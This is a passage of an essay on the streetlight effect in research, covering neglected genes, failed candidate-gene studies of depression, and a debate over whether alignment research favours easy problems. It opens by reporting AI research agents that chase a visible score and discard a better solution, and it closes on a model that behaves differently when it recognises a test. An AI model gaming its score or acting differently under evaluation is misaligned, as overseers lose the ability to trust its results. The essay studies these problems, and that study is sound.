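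An agent that pursues the score for longer can also discard a better solution. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent searching for a formula to fit some data. Within eight minutes it found the one that would do best on hidden data from outside the original range, then replaced it while chasing a higher score on the visible data. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that was given several measures and told why each one mattered, but never questioned the main one.

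*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. A system repeatedly modified the program that controls a research agent and kept the versions that scored well. For the versions tested, the gains carried over to four outside benchmarks that had played no part in choosing them, including programming contests and machine-learning competitions. Those benchmarks mostly reward the skill the system had selected for, writing code to raise a given score. They can fairly test whether the agents got better at that, but they are a poor test of whether an agent would notice that the score was the wrong thing to raise.

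## What happens when a whole field works where its tools work best?

Researchers in a field can misjudge how well their tools work even if none of them hides a failure or picks a target after seeing the results. The program described earlier could read 60% of an archive's 100 clean registers but only 10% of its 900 stained ones. If every team that uses it works only on clean registers, the published success rate will be 60%, although the program could read only 15% of the whole archive.

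Each paper is correct, and a full count of attempts wouldn't help, because nobody attempted the stained registers. The mistake lies in going from "our tools solve the problems we study" to "our tools solve the problems there are". Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error:

P(solvable | studied) / P(solvable) = P(studied | solvable) / P(studied).

In the example, the teams study 40% of the registers that the program can read (60 of 150) but only 10% of the whole archive. The literature therefore makes the program look four times as widely useful as it is.

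The streetlight effect is named after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan discussed this kind of search alongside what he called the law of the instrument: a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs hammering. The streetlight effect concerns which problems researchers choose, while Kaplan's law also covers how they describe them, since scientists tend to state problems so that solving them takes the skills they already have. This can be harder to notice because the problem's name stays the same. A project to transcribe an archive can turn into a project to transcribe only its clean pages, and everyone involved may still call it "transcribing the archive".

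### Which genes biologists study

Humans have about 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and biologists concentrate on a minority of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers had been written about each gene, using only the gene's own properties. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for 12,948 genes, trained a model on 90% of the genes, and used it to predict the number of papers on the rest. They repeated this at least 400 times with different splits. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. With only the 15 most useful features, it was 0.61.

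Many of the 15 features affect how easily a biologist could study a gene with older methods. For example, a gene that produces a lot of RNA and protein in many tissues is easier to detect. The length of the gene and the electric charge of its protein also helped to predict the number of papers. But some of the features measure how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene, and low tolerance is a sign that the gene matters. So the prediction alone doesn't prove that biologists preferred easy genes to important ones.

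Research funding gives clearer evidence. The same kind of model predicted how much money the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Even the 0.43 probably partly reflects past attention, because a gene that nobody has studied will have few known links to disease.

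Research also stayed concentrated on the genes scientists had studied early. Genes they had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Another 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication. Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help someone plan an experiment for 83% of these. One neglected gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but biologists had only recently followed it up.

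Better tools don't necessarily change what a field studies. Many experiments now measure thousands of genes at once, which should draw attention to neglected ones. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) examined 148 studies of gene activity. In these studies, 18,295 genes changed in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them. A small number is expected because an abstract has room for only a few genes, but the 161 were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited these experiments also mostly kept to well-known genes.

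Biologists might avoid obscure genes because they expect fewer citations. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001 papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations, though papers on experiments that measured many genes at once showed no clear advantage. The comparison covers only published papers, so it will overstate the citations a typical project on an obscure gene would bring if biologists write up such work only when the result is striking.

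The habit persisted even when the problem was urgent. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers had so far ignored genes implicated by genome-wide data unless those genes were already well studied. The paper appeared early in the pandemic and acknowledged that the pattern might change.

### How a decent result can stop a search

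Even perfectly rational researchers may all search where it is easiest to look. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, using a model in which people choose among projects of unknown value and can see what the others find.

Suppose there are five projects. Each has a 10% chance of being worth 10, a 30% chance of being worth 4 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. At least five players each choose one project per round for two rounds, and they see all the first-round results before choosing again. Players who pick the same project each get its full value. If they start with no information, they try all five projects in the first round, which gives them a 41% chance of finding one worth 10. Each player earns about 8.3 on average over the two rounds.

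Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 4. A player who takes it twice is sure of 8. A player who explores alone can expect 2.2 in the first round and 4.6 in the second, or 6.8 in total. So everyone takes the known project, nobody finds a 10, and the average falls to 8. Accurate information has made the group worse off because each player ignores the value of a discovery to the others.

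In a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, telling players about a medium-value project cut the chance of finding the best outcome by 56%, although total earnings fell by only 5%. The researchers then looked at genetic research on 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where all the early finds had been poor. Diseases differ in many other ways, so the researchers also used the fact that some human genes have mouse counterparts, which makes them cheaper to study and affects which genes scientists examine first. That analysis supported the same conclusion. But they identified breakthroughs by the strength of the published evidence, so an excellent gene that nobody followed up would not count.

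### Candidate genes for depression

Depression tends to run in families, and in the 1990s researchers began testing whether particular genes explained this. They couldn't afford to scan whole genomes, so they chose "candidate" genes from theories about the biology of depression. Their favourite was SLC6A4, which helps to control the brain chemical serotonin. It suited the theory, and their tools could detect one of its variants fairly easily because the variant was common and large. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a search for papers on genetic associations with depression returned more than 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

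Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, retested the 18 genes that had appeared in at least ten studies of depression. They pre-registered their analyses and used data on 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis sample. They looked at several measures of depression, and at whether childhood abuse, other traumas or poverty changed a gene's effect. An influential 2003 study had reported such an interaction, in which stressful events led to depression more often in people with one version of the serotonin variant.

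Only one of the 16 variants tested, in a gene called COMT, had an effect that passed the significance threshold on any measure, and each copy changed the severity score by less than 2%. With eight measures per variant, there were 128 tests at a threshold of about 0.003. If none of the variants mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. No interaction with trauma or poverty passed the threshold. Another gene, DRD2, was associated with depression in one of the two main datasets but not in the other. As a group, the 18 candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

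Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues answered that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66% in the same data, so the measures could detect a real cause. In simulations, they could still reliably detect effects large enough for small studies to find, even when they assigned half the diagnoses and half the trauma exposures by coin toss.

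Most of the published findings were probably false, which was a more serious failure than the neglect of difficult genes. A review of studies of genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. Reliably detecting even the strongest single variant in a 2018 genome-wide study would take about 34,100. In the review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat them. The choice of target made the problem worse, because a chance link between depression and a serotonin gene looked like confirmation of the theory.

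Researchers now use genome-wide scans to test millions of common genetic variants, whether or not they have a theoretical reason to suspect them. They usually require a p-value below 0.00000005, which allows for about a million independent tests. Readers therefore know how many variants were tested to produce each finding. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with major depression with more than four million others. Among people of European ancestry, scores built from the results explain up to 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression. This is a modest success, but any common variant could have emerged from the search.

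However, standard scans can miss the effects of repeated stretches of DNA, such as the serotonin variant, because they read only single letters. Border and colleagues had to infer four of these repeats from nearby letters, and the inferred versions matched direct measurements at least 92% of the time. Candidate-gene research also continued after the scans. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews studies of whether particular genes alter the effect of exercise on depression, and concludes that any single common variant is unlikely to alter it in a large and dependable way.

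### Does alignment research favour easy problems?

In December 2024, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that a similar process had taken over AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He takes it as given that most of the field avoids the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives much more capable AI. He refers readers to earlier essays for that case and explains in this one how it happened.

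Wentworth's main explanation is that researchers tend to continue, and funders tend to pay, when they can see results. Anyone can see whether a researcher is producing results, but nobody can easily tell whether the work makes a future superintelligence safer. He imagines two newcomers. Alice looks for a way to make an AI reveal what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors that people would use to check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge, and he stays after getting some small results.

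This process can leave most of a field working on easy problems even if nobody prefers them. If 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second leave the field, then after two years two people will be working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. An outsider would see 94% of the field working on easy problems and might conclude that its members had judged those problems more important.

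Wentworth adds three more causes. AI companies have a reason to endorse whichever safety theory lets them keep building. Individual researchers also "flinch" when they see a hard problem and no way to begin, turning to an easier one before they have thought of a justification. He also thinks the field recruited too many ordinary science students through university clubs, when the hard problems require roughly the knowledge of someone with a physics PhD. He proposes recruiting people with that knowledge and giving them a community largely separate from the existing one.

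The selection argument is sound, but it can't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones, and Wentworth says so. Similarly, counts of papers couldn't show that biologists were neglecting important genes, so Stoeger and colleagues needed a separate measure of importance, such as associations with disease in genome-wide scans. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so Wentworth has to rely on his own judgement of which problems matter.

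His account of recruitment is weaker. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates. Another critic pointed out that many people with physics doctorates already work in the field. If most of them also work on easy problems, better rewards for difficult work would probably help more than cleverer recruits.

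### Defences of the streetlight

People often learn to solve a hard problem by working on an easier version of it. Mathematicians and engineers often say "I'm only trying to make useful progress on a simpler case," and they are often right, though Wentworth counts this among the excuses of people who flinch. Genetics offers some support. Papers reporting new human genes were unusually likely to cite work on the genes of other species, many of which are easier to study. When Stoeger and colleagues added the dates of discoveries in other species, the correlation between the predicted and actual dates of first reports on human genes rose from 0.48 to 0.71. But the easier work also influenced which human genes scientists studied next, and those with no counterpart in other species remained less studied.

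Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people can still make progress. Wentworth agreed, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most influential. He suggested asking whether a result would still be useful once people had solved the rest of the problem. He judged interpretability fairly favorably by this standard, and thought it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected it to have.

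Another defence is that many people searching in different places will cover more ground than any planner could. *Look Under the Light Post* compares each person's skills to a separate streetlight and advises people to search under their own, then tell others if they find something. This works only if the lights are in different places, but in the model by Hoelzemann and colleagues, everybody moves to the same one. The essay partly allows for this by recommending problems that others neglect, but it doesn't explain why funders would pay for them.

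The most serious objection is that the "hard problems" may not yet be stated clearly enough for anyone to solve. One critic of Wentworth noted that the lists of core problems he cites all differ, and that many items are only worrying observations, such as that nobody knows what happens inside a large network. Fermat's Last Theorem was hard, but everybody knew what a proof would have to show. A researcher who sticks with a badly stated problem can waste as many years as one who keeps to easy ones. The critic suspects that alignment researchers once wasted time this way on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and that one institute emphasised it partly because it was best able to hire people in that subject. If so, convenience also influenced which hard problems researchers worked on.

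### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Each side could list ten problems that it thinks must be solved to make a superintelligence safe, and describe what would count as progress on each. Several years later, independent judges could trace where any progress came from. If it relied mainly on methods that researchers had developed for easier tasks, the defenders of tractable work would have a good case. If it came mainly from people who had started with the listed problems, Wentworth would have a good case. If independent experts couldn't agree on what the descriptions meant, that would support the complaint that the problems are badly posed.

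Funders could test Wentworth's explanations separately by giving five years of pay, with no duty to publish, to a random selection of researchers who want to work on hard problems. If pressure for visible results drives people away, researchers with these grants should stay on hard problems much longer than those without them. If they drift to easier work just as quickly, either flinching is a better explanation or the problems are intractable for now.

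Both tests depend on someone being able to recognise progress. In *leogao's shortform*, Gao worries that extra effort won't help if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad. He adds that capability researchers have made rapid progress even though their measures are imperfect too. Alignment researchers might do the same, but a flawed measure of safety could hide the failures that matter most.

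### What AI researchers can borrow from genetics

The main advantage of a genome-wide scan is that nobody picks the targets by hand, and AI researchers can copy it. Experiments on existing models are often easy to rerun, so a team can test a method on hundreds of randomly drawn tasks instead of one that looks promising. It could also retest a field's favourite findings together on far more data, with methods and thresholds fixed beforehand, as Border and colleagues did. A random comparison group would help too. The candidate genes looked special until someone compared them with ordinary genes, and the same might be true of the behaviours or internal features that AI researchers like to study.

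Geneticists have a nearly complete list of human genes, so they can say which ones they have neglected. AI research differs here because no one has a comparable list of the ways an AI system could fail. Past conversations can't substitute for one, and published tasks are worse because they reflect the preferences of the people who published them.

Human genes also change little between studies, whereas a result about a language model may be out of date within months. The systems that worry Wentworth most don't exist yet, so no one can include them in a sample. Researchers can partly make up for this by pre-registering predictions about each model before its release. A run of correct predictions would give some reason to trust the method on the next model, provided that model resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is risky if the new model is much better at recognising tests and behaves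 differently when it recognises one.
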